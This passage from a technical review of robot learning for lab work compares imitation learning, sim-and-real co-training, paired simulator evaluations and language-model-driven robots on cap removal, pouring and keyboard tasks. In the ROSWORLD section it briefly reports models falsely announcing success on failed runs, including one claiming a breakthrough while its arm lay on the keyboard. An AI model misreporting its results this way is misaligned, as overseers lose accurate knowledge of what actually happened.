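These samples are small, and eight successes in ten trials are compatible with a true success rate of about 44% to 97%. The *GRAFT* figures also come from the end of practice, while the policy was still changing, so a separate test of the finished policy could give a different result.

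The criteria were sometimes loose too. Suzuki and colleagues judged the amount of powder by eye, which is much less precise than the milligram accuracy of the spoon experiments described earlier. Most of their failures were small misalignments, such as a tube that missed its hole in the rack. The policy succeeded in 26 of 30 attempts when the instructions named the objects and the arm to use, compared with 16 when they were as brief as "brush the tube".

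Ren and colleagues tested more thoroughly, with 50 attempts per task in each of four conditions. Objects in the demonstrations were placed within a 5 × 5 cm area, and "new positions" were outside it.

| Condition | Shake a liquid | Pour | Start a magnetic stirrer | Insert and remove a funnel | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar positions, clear bench | 92% | 86% | 88% | 80% | 86.5% |
| Familiar positions, clutter | 86% | 78% | 80% | 76% | 80% |
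| New positions, clear bench | 84% | 76% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| New positions, clutter | 80% | 72% | 74% | 70% | 74% |

The success rate for pouring fell from 86% to 72%. That drop alone could be due to chance, since a gap at least as large would appear in about one in seven comparisons between equally good conditions. But success rates fell on all four tasks, and total successes fell from 173 to 148 in 200 attempts, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

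Ren and colleagues conclude that simulated pretraining transfers to hardware, but their comparison doesn't isolate its effect. Two general-purpose models, DreamZero and π0.5, averaged 87% and 85% on the clear bench with familiar positions, almost the same as LabVLA's 86.5%. A fair test would train LabVLA both with and without the simulated laboratory. The 86% for pouring is a success rate and doesn't measure the accuracy of the volume poured.

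### Learning from video of people

People work faster with their own hands than when controlling a robot, so several methods try to learn from ordinary video of people. *Phantom* paints a robot arm over the human arm in the video. *Point Policy* represents the human hand and the robot gripper with the same set of points. *GHOST* learns intermediate goals from both human and robot data, but learns how to reach them from robot data alone.

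Xiao, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *H2RBench*, compared these three methods with a fourth, *AMPLIFY*, in simulated copies of real scenes. They fixed the number of robot demonstrations at 40 or 100 per task and added up to 300 human video demonstrations. The human video consistently improved performance at putting a mug on a plate and usually at stacking bowls, but often worsened it at putting a toy donut on a peg.

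*GHOST* did best, succeeding in 82% of attempts with the mug, 77% with the bowls and 35% with the peg. The other methods succeeded in 2 to 8% of attempts with the peg. This advantage fits the design of *GHOST*, because the last few millimetres depend on contact and *GHOST* learns that part from robots. It was also the only one of the four methods to use the wrist camera, which may account for some of the gap.

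The gains from human video came mostly early in a task, while the robot was carrying something, and shrank near the final contact. Adding more video often improved the peg task little or not at all. Racking a tube resembles the peg task more than the mug task, so a laboratory could reasonably use video to teach a robot where to move objects and teleoperation to teach it how to insert them.

Human video can also supply the real images that simulation lacks. In *Sim-and-Human Co-training for Data-Efficient and Scene-Generalizable Bimanual Manipulation*, Fang, Liang and colleagues (2026) used simulation to train the parts of a policy that produce robot movements, and human video to train the part that processes real images. They combined these parts and fine-tuned the result on 80 real demonstrations per task. In unfamiliar scenes, the policy succeeded in 62.5% of attempts at four household-style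 tasks, compared with 8.8% for a policy trained on the real demonstrations alone.

### What a simulated demonstration is worth

Co-training means training one policy on simulated and real data together, usually with

L = w L_sim + (1 − w) L_real

where L_sim and L_real are the behaviour-cloning errors on each kind of data and w is the simulated share of each training batch.

In *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining of Diffusion Policies for Planar Pushing*, Wei, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) measured how the value of simulated data changes with the amount of real data. The task was to push a T-shaped block to a target position, and the team tested each policy 20 times on a real robot.

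| Real demonstrations | Real data only | Best mixture with 500 or 2,000 simulated ones |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2/20 | 14/20 |
| 50 | 10/20 | 19/20 |
| 150 | 20/20 | No gain |

These results give a rough estimate of how many simulated demonstrations equal one real one. Linear interpolation between the real-only scores puts 14 successes at about 90 real demonstrations. The simulated demonstrations therefore helped about as much as 80 real ones, or one real demonstration for every 6 to 25 simulated ones. The ratio is similar with 50 real demonstrations. With 150, adding simulated demonstrations made no measurable difference because the real data alone already gave a perfect score.

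The exchange rate probably overstates the value of simulated data, since the team reports the best of several mixtures. But the benefit itself is well supported, because every mixture beat real data alone at 10 and 50 demonstrations. Performance dropped sharply as the share of real data approached zero, which suggests that even a few real demonstrations are worth recording.

Wei and colleagues then used a second simulator in place of the real world, which allowed 200 attempts per policy. Adding simulated data improved success up to a limit, and only more data from the target environment raised that limit. More accurate simulated physics seemed likely to help more than better images. Perfectly matched images lowered success because they no longer showed which environment the policy was in, and the two environments required different pushes.

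Maddukuri and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks with an arm and a humanoid robot. Success averaged 45% over six tasks with 20 to 50 real demonstrations each, and 83% with simulated data added. When the added data came only from simulations built for other tasks, success averaged 77%.

Both the amount and the share of simulated data affected success. Cutting the simulated demonstrations from 10,000 to 500 lowered success on one task from 67% to 53%, still above the 44% from real data alone. On another task, with 20 real and 1,000 simulated demonstrations, drawing 99% of training samples from simulation worked best, with 95% success. Raising that share to 99.9% lowered success to 60%. An equal split was also worse than 99%, probably because it repeats each real demonstration about 50 times as often as each simulated one, which encourages the policy to memorise the real ones.

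*Variable-Friction In-Hand Manipulation for Arbitrary Objects via Diffusion-Based Imitation Learning* (2025) reports that, with 10,000 simulated recordings held fixed, success stopped rising after 200 real ones. The best policy trained on both reached 93% success, compared with 73% for real data alone.

In *DreamFAR* (2026), operators recorded demonstrations by driving a simulated robot in real time. A policy trained on 75 real and 75 simulated demonstrations succeeded 63% of the time at putting bags of chips in a basket, nearly double the rate with the 75 real ones alone. But as in the wiring tests, the mixed dataset was also larger, and the experiment did not include a policy trained on 150 real demonstrations. The gain therefore doesn't show how many simulated demonstrations are equivalent to one real demonstration.

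None of these co-training studies used a liquid. Maddukuri and colleagues used a ping-pong ball in their pouring task, and they say their method has not yet covered liquids, deformable objects or high-precision insertion.

### The cost in operator hours

Suzuki and colleagues' 1,300 demonstrations took about eight hours to record, or 22 seconds each. The operator also has to reset the bench between recordings, and if each reset takes 30 seconds, the total for the three tasks is about 19 hours. At the same pace, including resets, Ren and colleagues' 50 demonstrations would take about 45 minutes per task. *GRAFT* needs only ten demonstrations, but someone has to supervise the robot's 45 minutes of practice.

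On these figures, a protocol with 20 distinct skills would take roughly 125 operator hours with the first method and 15 to 20 hours with either of the others. These estimates exclude failed recordings and camera setup time.

Simulated demonstrations also need human operators. For each kitchen task, Maddukuri and colleagues recorded 100 demonstrations in simulation, which software expanded to 10,000 by adapting them to new object positions. The co-trained policy therefore depended on 150 human demonstrations, 50 of them on the real robot. The humanoid trials give a cleaner comparison. Adding 10 simulated recordings per task, expanded to 1,000, to 20 real ones raised the humanoid's average success from 60% to 83%.

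Fang and colleagues collected simulated data and human video each five times as fast as real demonstrations. They also compared methods with equal collection time, spending half of the robot's time on recording people while simulation ran in parallel. The method that used both extra sources beat the best method that used only one by 35 percentage points.

### A changed room, camera or object

The main weakness of imitation is that policies are sensitive to changes in conditions that the recordings did not vary. Fang and colleagues' policy trained on real data alone worked reasonably well in familiar scenes but fell to the 8.8% mentioned above when backgrounds, lighting, clutter and objects changed together. When Maddukuri and colleagues left the middle of the workspace out of the real demonstrations, the arm succeeded in 11% of attempts with objects there. Adding simulated demonstrations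 that covered the middle raised this to 28%, which is still poor.

When the simulated camera did not match the real one, the success rate fell from 67% to 56% for the arm and from 95% to 70% for the humanoid. Moving a real camera after training creates a similar mismatch with all the laboratory's existing recordings, so it makes sense to fix cameras rigidly to the robot or its bench.

The laboratory trials provide little evidence of how the policies handle larger changes. Ren and colleagues moved the objects and added clutter, but none of the three laboratory studies reports a test in a second room, with a relocated camera, or with glassware from another supplier. Their success rates are therefore best treated as results for the bench used in each study.

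A laboratory can vary those conditions while recording, as Fang and colleagues did by filming people in 12 settings. It should also retest the policy after any change, with enough attempts to notice a problem. If a move cuts a policy's true success rate from 90% to 60%, the robot still has about a 17% chance of succeeding in at least 8 of 10 test attempts. Requiring at least 16 successes in 20 attempts reduces that chance to about 5%, and a policy that still works 90% of the time would pass this longer test about 96% of the time.

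## Paired tests: how well simulated scores predict real ones

A laboratory that retests its policies after every change to the bench needs many real trials. A simulator could replace some of those trials if its scores predicted the real scores. Researchers check this with paired evaluation, in which they run the same policies on matched tasks in simulation and on hardware and compare the scores.

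### Three measures of agreement

Let S_i be the simulated success rate of policy i, R_i its real success rate, and S̄ and R̄ the averages over N policies. The Pearson correlation is

r = Σ (S_i − S̄)(R_i − R̄) / √( Σ (S_i − S̄)² · Σ (R_i − R̄)² )

The correlation equals 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line and is near 0 when the two sets of scores have no linear relationship. Any rising line gives a correlation of 1, so a simulator has a correlation of 1 even if every score it produces is exactly 30 points above the real one.

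The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) measures mistakes in the order. For each pair of policies, the violation V_ij is |R_i − R_j| if the simulator puts the two in the wrong order, and 0 otherwise. Then

MMRV = (1/N) Σ_i max_j V_ij

This takes the worst violation involving each policy and averages over policies. Swapping two policies with almost equal real success rates therefore costs little.

The mean bias is the average of S_i − R_i. It is positive when the simulator is too optimistic.

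The table below shows an invented example in which two simulators predict the success rates of four policies that put tubes into a rack.

| | Real robot | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 60% | 90% | 45% |
| Policy B | 45% | 80% | 60% |
| Policy C | 35% | 60% | 20% |
| Policy D | 20% | 50% | 35% |
| Pearson correlation | | 0.98 | 0.47 |
| MMRV | | 0 | 0.15 |
| Mean bias | | +30 points | 0 |

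For Simulator 1, the simulated scores average 70% and the real rates average 40%. The products of their deviations from these averages add up to 900, and the squared deviations add up to 1,000 for the scores and 850 for the real rates. The correlation is therefore r = 900/√850,000 = 0.98.

Simulator 1 ranks all four policies correctly but gets every success rate wrong by 25 to 35 points. A laboratory could safely use it to choose policy A. If the laboratory also relied on the simulated 90% success rate, however, it would expect the robot to rack ten tubes without a miss about 35% of the time, when the true figure is 0.6%. Simulator 2's errors average to zero, but it would lead the laboratory to choose policy B, whose success rate on the real robot is 15 points lower than A's.

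A high correlation from a few policies can also be luck. A simulator with no predictive value would still put three policies in the right order one time in six, and five policies one time in 120. With three policies and normally distributed scores, its scores would have a correlation of at least 0.98 with the real ones about 6% of the time.

Predicting which tasks are harder is also easier than predicting which of two similar policies is better. The three pairs of success rates from the RoboChemGym replays have a correlation of 0.99 and a mean bias of 2 percentage points, but they compare three task lengths for one system, and longer tasks fail more often in almost any simulator.

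### SIMPLER, REALM and the 2026 comparison

SIMPLER, released in 2024, established paired evaluation for policies trained on real robot data. It rebuilt real set-ups in simulation and focused on reducing errors in how the scene looks and how the arm responds to commands. It also introduced Mean Maximum Rank Violation (MMRV), which measures how badly simulated scores misrank policies. SIMPLER showed that a carefully matched simulator could rank policies in the same order as real-robot tests, but the study covered few skills and objects and only one camera view.

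In *REALM*, Sedlacek, Yefanov and colleagues (2025) added a wrist camera, more than 3,500 objects and 15 kinds of change to the scene, object or instruction. They tuned the friction and inertia of the simulated arm's joints until the arm closely followed three recorded movements. They ran three VLAs on seven tasks under five of these kinds of change, in nearly 800 pairs of real and simulated runs. The real and simulated scores correlated strongly and were close to equal.

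However, these scores measured progress through a task, not whether the robot completed it. Putting an object in a container has five equally weighted stages: reaching, grasping, lifting, moving close and placing it inside. A robot that always drops the object just after lifting it scores 60% without ever finishing the task. Agreement on progress is useful for diagnosing a policy, but it doesn't show that the simulator predicts completed tasks equally well.

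*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) followed with an independent comparison of 11,800 simulated runs and 1,115 real ones. It tested five VLAs on nine tabletop tasks in SIMPLER, REALM and VLA-Arena, a benchmark that runs on MuJoCo, and varied the scene's appearance, the layout, the wording of the instruction and the object. The table shows averages over these four kinds of variation, except for SIMPLER, which has no setting for unfamiliar objects and is averaged over the other three.

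| Simulator | Pearson correlation | MMRV |
|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER | 0.40 | 0.128 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.73 | 0.060 |
| REALM | 0.79 | 0.030 |
| REALM, after fine-tuning the policies on simulated demonstrations | 0.88 | 0.015 |

SIMPLER's correlation was much weaker here than earlier results suggested, probably because the policies, tasks and robot differed from those it was built around. A simulator's validity in one set-up does not seem to carry over automatically to another.

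The averages also hide large differences between kinds of change. VLA-Arena's correlation was 0.99 for reworded instructions and 0.24 for changes in the scene's appearance, while SIMPLER's was 0.09 for wording and 0.70 for appearance. A laboratory that wants to know whether a new lamp will disrupt its robot should therefore look for evidence on lighting, since a good average may come from other kinds of change.

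Fine-tuning helped because it gave the policies some experience of the simulator's images and physics, so their scores depended less on how well they coped with an unfamiliar simulator. Ten demonstrations per task gave the best agreement. With 20, the ranking was still reasonable, but the simulator was worse at predicting which changes would hurt a policy than it had been without fine-tuning. The team suspects that the policies had begun to memorise the simulated tasks. A laboratory would need real trials to find the right number of demonstrations, which reduces the amount of real testing that simulation saves.

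The team also tested whether the exact objects matter. In a task of putting a banana in a box, they replaced the banana with corn, a zucchini, a hot dog, a carrot and a cucumber in turn. The success rates changed, but the ranking of the policies did not. All of these objects are long, opaque and easy to grip, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of replacing a plastic tube with a glass one.

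### Simulations of a single bench

A laboratory can simulate its own bench instead of using a general benchmark. Sato, Matsushima and colleagues (2026) did this in *DREAM*, starting from a short video of the workspace. They made an image model of the surroundings for rendering and a much simpler model for physics, containing only the robot, the movable objects and a flat surface. They trained three kinds of policy on 100 real demonstrations per task, then tested them in simulation and in reality from matched starting positions.

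One task was to put a block in a bowl, and the other was to put a banana and a peach on a plate. The correlations between simulated and real scores were 0.98 and 0.99, and the simulator ranked the policies correctly on both tasks. Simulated success rates were 7 to 14 percentage points lower than real ones, except for one policy that scored the same in both.

These correlations are excellent, but each is based on only three policies, and each real success rate on only 15 trials. One trial changes a success rate by 6.7 percentage points, so the gaps between simulated and real scores amount to about one or two trials each. The simulator probably underestimated real success, since nearly all the gaps were in the same direction, but their exact size is uncertain.

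In *SO-101 Bench*, Hickok (2026) found the opposite bias. He built a simulated copy of a low-cost arm and ran five systems on 45 layouts, once in simulation and once on the real robot. The tasks included putting household objects in a bin, placing one between two others and pushing one in a given direction. Four of the systems were VLAs fine-tuned only on simulated demonstrations. The fifth was a language model that wrote code to control the arm and used the best of those VLAs, Galaxea 0.5, for grasping.

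| System | Simulation | Real robot | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with Galaxea 0.5 | 84% | 64% | +20 points |
| Galaxea 0.5 | 67% | 53% | +13 points |
| GR00T N1.7 | 56% | 24% | +31 points |
| π0.5 | 49% | 18% | +31 points |
| MolmoAct2 | 24% | 16% | +9 points |

The ranking was the same in simulation and on the real arm, so the MMRV was 0, and the correlation was 0.90. Simulated success rates were about 21 points higher on average. Of the 225 pairs of runs, 126 succeeded in simulation, and the real arm repeated 69 of those successes. Another 10 pairs succeeded only on the real arm.

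Some of the ranking may be luck. The two weakest systems had 8 and 7 real successes, so one different outcome would have tied them. The ranking of the stronger systems is more secure. Hickok's 95% interval for the MMRV runs from 0 to 0.169.

Hickok also reports that SimFoundry, the system described earlier that rebuilds scenes from video, achieved a correlation of 0.911 and an MMRV of 0.018 across five kinds of policy. Building the scene carefully seems to matter. In another study he cites, the correlation across ten test conditions was 0.90 with a purpose-built scene and 0.51 with an automatic reconstruction left at its default settings.

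### Why the bias changes sign

Where a policy was trained explains much of the difference between DREAM and SO-101 Bench. Sato and colleagues trained their policies on the real robot, so the simulation was unfamiliar and the policies did worse there. Hickok's VLAs learned the tasks in simulation and did worse on the real robot, in a room that the training scenes did not include. The policies that Jin and colleagues trained only in simulation also scored higher there than on the real robot.

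Another of Hickok's experiments shows how easily differences in training can reverse the sign of the gap between simulated and real scores. He fine-tuned one copy of a VLA on real demonstrations and tested it on the real arm, and fine-tuned another on simulated demonstrations and tested it in simulation. Over 906 matched episodes, the policy trained on real data succeeded in 61% and the one trained on simulated data in 45%. The simulated training set was only half as large, so the 16-point gap doesn't show that the simulator was harder than reality. Comparing published simulated and real scores risks the same confusion if they come from different training runs.

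Differences in physics and scoring also contribute to the gap between simulated and real scores. The real plastic bin in Hickok's tests was much lighter than the simulated one, so the arm often knocked it out of place, which counted as a failure. GR00T N1.7 put a single object in the bin in all nine simulated attempts but in only three of nine real ones. Hickok had also shrunk many of the larger simulated objects to 0.7 to 0.9 of their real size. Other errors make a simulator too pessimistic. For example, the RoboTwin basket that ejected cans turned correct placements into failures.

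These causes can offset one another. ManiGuard, described below, fine-tuned its policies on simulated demonstrations, yet their average success was almost the same in simulation and on hardware. Where a policy was trained therefore gives a good first guess at the direction of the bias, but the guess can be wrong.

This makes a general correction impossible, and even a correction for one bench is rough. A straight line fitted to Hickok's five pairs of scores predicts the real rates from the simulated ones with an average error of 8.5 points. The error would probably be larger for a sixth system, because the line was fitted to these five.

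### Success rates and safety violations

A policy can finish a task and still knock over a beaker on the way. *ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore scored success and safety separately. In simulation, a program checked every step against formal rules, such as never dropping or toppling an object. On the real robot, an operator judged whether the policy had broken the rules.

The paired test used three VLAs and two tasks: taking an object out of cluttered tableware and opening a drawer without toppling anything. The team tested each policy in the familiar scene and in a changed one, where the target had a new colour or the objects had moved. Each of the twelve combinations of policy, task and scene had 30 simulated and 30 real runs.

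| Measure | Correlation over the twelve combinations | Simulated total | Real total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | 0.91 | 131 of 360 (36%) | 134 of 360 (37%) |
| Safety violation | 0.09 | 46 of 360 (13%) | 123 of 360 (34%) |

The simulator appears to predict real task success very well, with a high correlation and almost no average bias. It was nearly useless for predicting safety, where the correlation was close to zero and the real robot broke the rules almost three times as often as the simulated one.

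Most of the difference came from the cluttered scene after the team changed it. The policies broke no rules in 90 simulated runs but broke them in 53 of 90 real runs. A correlation for violations can't be calculated within the cluttered scenes, because every simulated value is zero, which makes the formula's denominator zero.

Part of the gap may arise because the physical scenes only approximately matched the simulated ones and because a human operator may apply a rule differently from a program. But in the full simulated benchmark, no policy broke the rules on the clutter task, not even those that usually failed to retrieve the target. This suggests that the simulated objects were too hard to topple or that the program's check missed some accidents.

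Success is probably easier to predict because it depends mostly on reaching and gripping the right object. Whether a glass topples depends on a light, off-centre touch, where small errors in simulated friction, shape or the arm's path change the outcome. Spills, cracked tubes and contaminated tips are similar. If a simulated laboratory records only whether a sample reached its destination, its scores do not measure the risk of these events.

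### Learned video simulators

A video model can replace the physics engine, so nobody has to build three-dimensional models of objects or measure friction. For *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team fine-tuned Veo 2, which generates video from text, on recordings of robots. The fine-tuned model takes the current images from the robot's four cameras and a planned series of arm positions, and generates the images that should follow. The policy responds to those images with new movements, and the cycle repeats.

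The team tested eight versions of a VLA on five two-armed tasks, using 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Each simulated attempt lasted eight seconds, and people judged whether it had succeeded. The study included more than 1,600 real trials. The video model ranked the policies accurately, and its predicted success rates rose with the real ones but were too low. This underestimate fits the pattern above, because the policies had learned from real demonstrations.

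The team also edited the first image to add a coloured cloth, a soft toy or an unfamiliar object, then set up the same scene on a real table. For the strongest policy, the model correctly predicted that extra toys would affect performance least and a new object to handle would affect it most. The correlation was 0.86 and the MMRV 0.06, but these figures cover only four kinds of change for one policy. Comparing different policies on new objects was harder, because they all did badly.

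The same group used the model to look for behaviour that would be dangerous to provoke on hardware, and reproduced some of the examples on a real robot. The reproduced examples confirm that the model can find real hazards, but they don't measure how many it misses. Hickok notes that other published video models often predict success for attempts that failed.

*Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025) applied a similar method to surgical robots working on suture pads and also reported a strong correlation with results on the real robot. Suturing is closer to handling soft tubing than the household tasks are. However, a video model outputs only images. It can show a convincing pour without tracking how many millilitres have left the beaker, so a separate system would have to estimate the volume from the picture. It may also show a plausible but incorrect liquid level if its training videos rarely include laboratory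 glassware.

### Benchmarks without matched real tasks

Some benchmarks compare simulated and real performance without reproducing the same scenes. *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) tested five VLAs, all trained on real data, on 120 simulated tasks. The best, π0.5, succeeded 28% of the time. The paper reports that the overall results correlate with those of a separate real-world benchmark. This correlation is useful evidence that the simulator can identify generally capable policies, but it can't show whether a particular simulated task is too easy or too hard.

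RoboDojo, the benchmark in which a simulated tube flew off after release, has both simulated and real tasks and deliberately doesn't match them. This design tests a wider range of abilities, and a policy can't do well on the real tasks just by practising their simulated copies. But if a policy scores 60% on the simulated set and 30% on the real one, the difference could come from the simulator, the choice of tasks or both. None of the three measures above can separate these causes, so a policy's simulated score on RoboDojo should not be treated as a forecast of its real score.

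### Scores from simulated laboratories

None of the paired studies above used laboratory equipment. Simulated laboratories cover much more laboratory work, but there is far less evidence that their scores predict real ones. AutoBio has 16 tasks in a biology laboratory, including work with instruments and containers. LabUtopia has 30, ranging from single actions to long sequences with a mobile robot. Labimus adds powder and working instruments. In all three, a score mainly measures how policies perform under that simulator's rules.

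LabUtopia and AutoBio don't compute splashes, which limits what their scores can predict. A policy that pours cleanly and one that splashes can get the same score, and better rendering wouldn't change that.

The available comparisons with hardware come from other simulated laboratories, and none ranks policies. The RoboChemGym replays tested one system, and Darvish and colleagues' pour in MATTERIX was a single scripted movement. LabVLA's results on a real bench are evidence about training partly in a simulated laboratory, but they don't show whether simulated scores predict real ones.

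Radulov and colleagues compared nine powder spoons with their simulated copies, which is the closest thing to a laboratory ranking test. Like the hypothetical Simulator 1, their simulator was more useful for choosing a design than for predicting accuracy.

A research group could run a proper paired test of a simulated laboratory in about 50 hours of robot time. Testing five policies on ten tasks, with 20 real trials of each combination, would take 1,000 trials at three minutes each, including resetting the bench. Each policy would have 200 real trials, enough to measure its average success rate to within about 7 percentage points. With only 20 trials per task, a policy's success rate on any one task would be uncertain by about 20 points. The test could therefore rank policies overall but could not certify a policy for a single step such as capping a vial.

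The tasks would have to cover the common failures in laboratory work. An operator could score spills, knocked glassware and wrong volumes separately, since ManiGuard's results show that a good match on success doesn't guarantee a match on accidents. The policies should also include some of similar ability, because even a poor simulator can distinguish a policy that works from one that hardly moves, and one very weak policy can greatly raise the correlation.

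## Language models tested on planning and on physical execution

Most of the policies in the paired tests learned from robot demonstrations. General-purpose language models raise a different problem, because a model can describe a protocol correctly and still be unable to carry it out. Reports of success often don't distinguish between three of the levels described in the opening section: writing a correct plan, carrying out a plan with ready-made skills, and producing the motion itself.

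A program can grade a plan without a robot. Ready-made skills involve physical contact, but engineers have dealt with most of the difficulty in advance. Only a model that generates its own motion has to handle tight clearances, poor camera angles and missed grasps.

### Running plans on ready-made skills

Coscientist, the 2023 system introduced earlier, tested plans on existing equipment, and automation hardware made the movements. Zhu and Cai class it as a controlled physical experiment. They think such experiments can show that something is feasible with a particular apparatus, but usually not how it would perform unattended, over many repetitions or on other instruments. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* describes a later, similar arrangement in which GPT-5 controlled a remote laboratory through software.

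*LabEvolver* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists ORGANA, a robotic assistant for chemistry experiments published in 2025, among systems that rely on layouts specified by hand. Its own system instead finds the glassware with a depth camera. A language model then chooses from 11 types of action and sets the details, such as which beaker to use and how much to pour. Rules check each action before the arm moves, for example to stop it from picking up the pH meter while it is still holding a test tube. After each trial, the system writes down lessons for later trials, but the language model's weights stay the same.

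The pouring skill is a conventional controller. Controllers of this type set the speed of the wrist roughly as

ω = k_p (g − m) − k_d ṁ

where g is the target mass, m the mass on the balance and ṁ the rate at which it is rising. The arm stops pouring when the remaining amount, g − m, falls to a set margin, which allows for the overshoot described earlier. LabEvolver adjusts the two constants and the margin from experience. The margins it chose ranged from about 0.8 to 3.3 g.

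After 40 practice pours, the arm poured 20 g of water with an average error of 0.083 g, compared with 0.133 g for a hand-tuned controller. It also took 11 seconds instead of 20. Each figure comes from three pours, so the difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance. A larger test covered water, sugar solution and olive oil, with targets of 10 to 40 g. The arm came within 0.2 g of the target in 41 of 43 pours, with an average error of 0.081 g.

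That error is between 0.2% and 0.8% of the target, far lower than the 7 to 13% for the pours described earlier. But most of the accuracy comes from the balance and the controller. The language model found good settings, which shows that it can tune a skill but doesn't show that it can pour.

Another task was to bring a solution to pH 5 by adding acid or base and measuring after each addition. The team tried four methods, each with three language models (DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6).

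| Method | Runs that reached pH 5 | Average additions | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose actions directly | 0 of 3 | 2.7 | 11 min |
| Reason between actions | 3 of 3 | 5.7 | 26 min |
| Also track the bench and check each action | 3 of 3 | 4.7 | 25 min |
| Also use lessons from earlier trials | 3 of 3 | 2.3 | 13 min |

Each row covers only one run per model, so the order of the last three rows is uncertain. The failures in the top row may have occurred because the amount of acid a solution needs depends on what it contains, and a model can't know that amount without using the measurements.

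The arm can also correct mistakes in this task. If it adds too much acid, it can add base, although each correction leaves more dissolved salt. When the team set targets for both pH and electrical conductivity, which rises with dissolved salt, the system needed 21 additions without earlier experience and 11 with it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that people design the system's skills and safety rules, which may limit it when it faces an unfamiliar operation or a new kind of failure.

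### ROSWORLD: the same tasks by software and by robot

*ROSWORLD* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much worse models perform when they have to control the physical motion themselves. It used 40 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark in which models operate a desktop computer. The tasks cover ten areas, including spreadsheets, email and image editing. Five models first did the tasks through software that moved the pointer and typed for them, then by controlling a robot that had to press the keys and move the mouse. The same programs checked the results both times.

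The robot, keyboard and mouse are simulated in Isaac Sim. Pressing a simulated key down 2 mm sends the key press to a live Ubuntu computer, whose screen is shown on the simulated monitor. At each step, the model receives two camera views, the cameras' calibration, the joint angles and the contact forces, but not the positions of the keys. It replies with up to eight movements of at most 8 cm each, which ordinary control software converts into joint motion. A run ends after 100 replies.

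The team tested two robots. One was a single arm with a rigid probe, which can't hold down one key while pressing another. The other had two arms with jointed hands. Through software, the models completed between 31 and 39 of the 40 tasks. Their scores with the robots were much lower:

| Model | Tasks completed with the probe | Tasks completed with the hands |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 23 | 28 |
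| GPT-6.1 Sol | 15 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11 | 3 |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0 | 0 |

The models completed nearly all of these tasks in software, but only about a quarter of their 185 successes carried over to either robot. Astra repeated a larger share, 22 of its 39 with the probe and 28 with the hands.

The models also adapted their plans sensibly when working through the robots, finding ways to get the same result with the keyboard instead of the mouse. Mouse actions made up 43% of their software commands but only about 5 to 6% of their inputs through the robots. The more capable hands helped Astra but made Claude Opus 5.5 perform much worse, so better hands don't guarantee a better result.

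Most errors happened in the last few millimetres. The most common was a press that registered no keystroke, which happened in 27 to 32% of attempts by the two GPT models and 40 to 70% of attempts by the others. Most of these misses touched nothing when the models used the probe, and landed between keys or on the keyboard's case when they used the hands. The GPT models hit a wrong key in only 4 to 7% of attempts.

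The weaker models also lost track of the rest of the robot. When Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3-Flash used the probe, the arm or the probe's shaft struck 29 to 34% of the keys they pressed. GLM-5.3-Flash once reported a breakthrough in controlling the arm while the forearm was lying on the keyboard, where it pressed keys 35 times. On a laboratory bench, the same mistake could knock over glassware behind the gripper.

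Allowing more replies would probably not have helped much. Of the 304 failed runs, 239 used all 100 replies, and 217 of those made no new progress in the last 20. Astra completed 26 tasks with the hands within 80 replies and only two more by 100. Models wrongly announced success in just 15 failed runs. That is encouraging for laboratories that rely on a model to notice failures, although a computer screen shows the result of an action more clearly than a cloudy flask does.

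ROSWORLD uses a simulated robot, so it measures the gap between planning and contact, not the reality gap. Scores on a real keyboard could be higher or lower. Like Aggarwal and Welleck's simulations, this one pauses while the model thinks. A run of 100 replies took two to five hours, or roughly one to three minutes per reply. During one reply, a flask warming at 5 °C per minute would gain 6 to 15 °C.

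When the models missed a key, they could try again and lose only time. The same rate of misses would do more damage in laboratory steps that can't be repeated, unless the robot checks its position before each step.

### A coding agent in two laboratories

*WetRobo* (Oikawa, Endo and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest hardware evidence on model-generated motion in a laboratory. Its kit includes a robot arm, cameras, basic control code, 15 recorded demonstrations per task and a file of operating rules. A coding agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol, received instructions as short as "Lift the bottle cap," then wrote its own programs, ran them on the arm and revised them.

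| Task | Lab X | Lab Y |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the cap from a reagent bottle | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Open the incubator door | Succeeded | Failed, door left closed |

The agent also lifted the lid of a Petri dish, the task it attempted before the other two.

The cap trial in Lab Y shows how it worked. The agent found the cap by looking for white above the magenta liquid in the bottle, and used a depth reading to place it in space. It then had to learn how the arm's movements changed what the cameras saw. For small movements, the relationship is

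Δu = J Δx

where Δx is the movement of the gripper in millimetres, Δu the resulting shift in the image in pixels, and J a grid of numbers that depends on the camera's position. The agent nudged the arm along three axes, measured the shifts and solved for J. If a 5 mm movement shifts the image by 20 pixels, then an error of 12 pixels needs a correction of 3 mm. This is a small, automatic calibration, which the agent can repeat wherever someone puts the camera.

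The first three attempts to grip the cap failed. The agent recognised this because the jaws closed all the way and met almost no resistance. It turned the wrist and tried again, and this time the jaws stopped early and the load on the gripper rose. After three twists, the agent confirmed the grip with a short lift. The first successful grasp took 49 minutes in Lab Y and 62 minutes in Lab X.

In Lab X, the agent used simulation for collision checking rather than training. It built a MuJoCo model of the bench and checked there that a movement would not cause a collision before making it. Collision checking needs accurate shapes and positions but little knowledge of friction.

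For comparison, the team fine-tuned the VLA π0.5 on 25 demonstrations from Lab X. It removed the cap in Lab X but failed in Lab Y, where the gripper, cameras and lighting differed. This supports the earlier warning that imitation policies are tied to the bench where people recorded the demonstrations. But the comparison favours the coding agent, which had most of an hour to adapt to Lab Y, while the VLA had no new data. At the recording pace estimated earlier, an operator could record 25 demonstrations in Lab Y in about 22 minutes, plus training time. A fair test would include a VLA retrained on those demonstrations.

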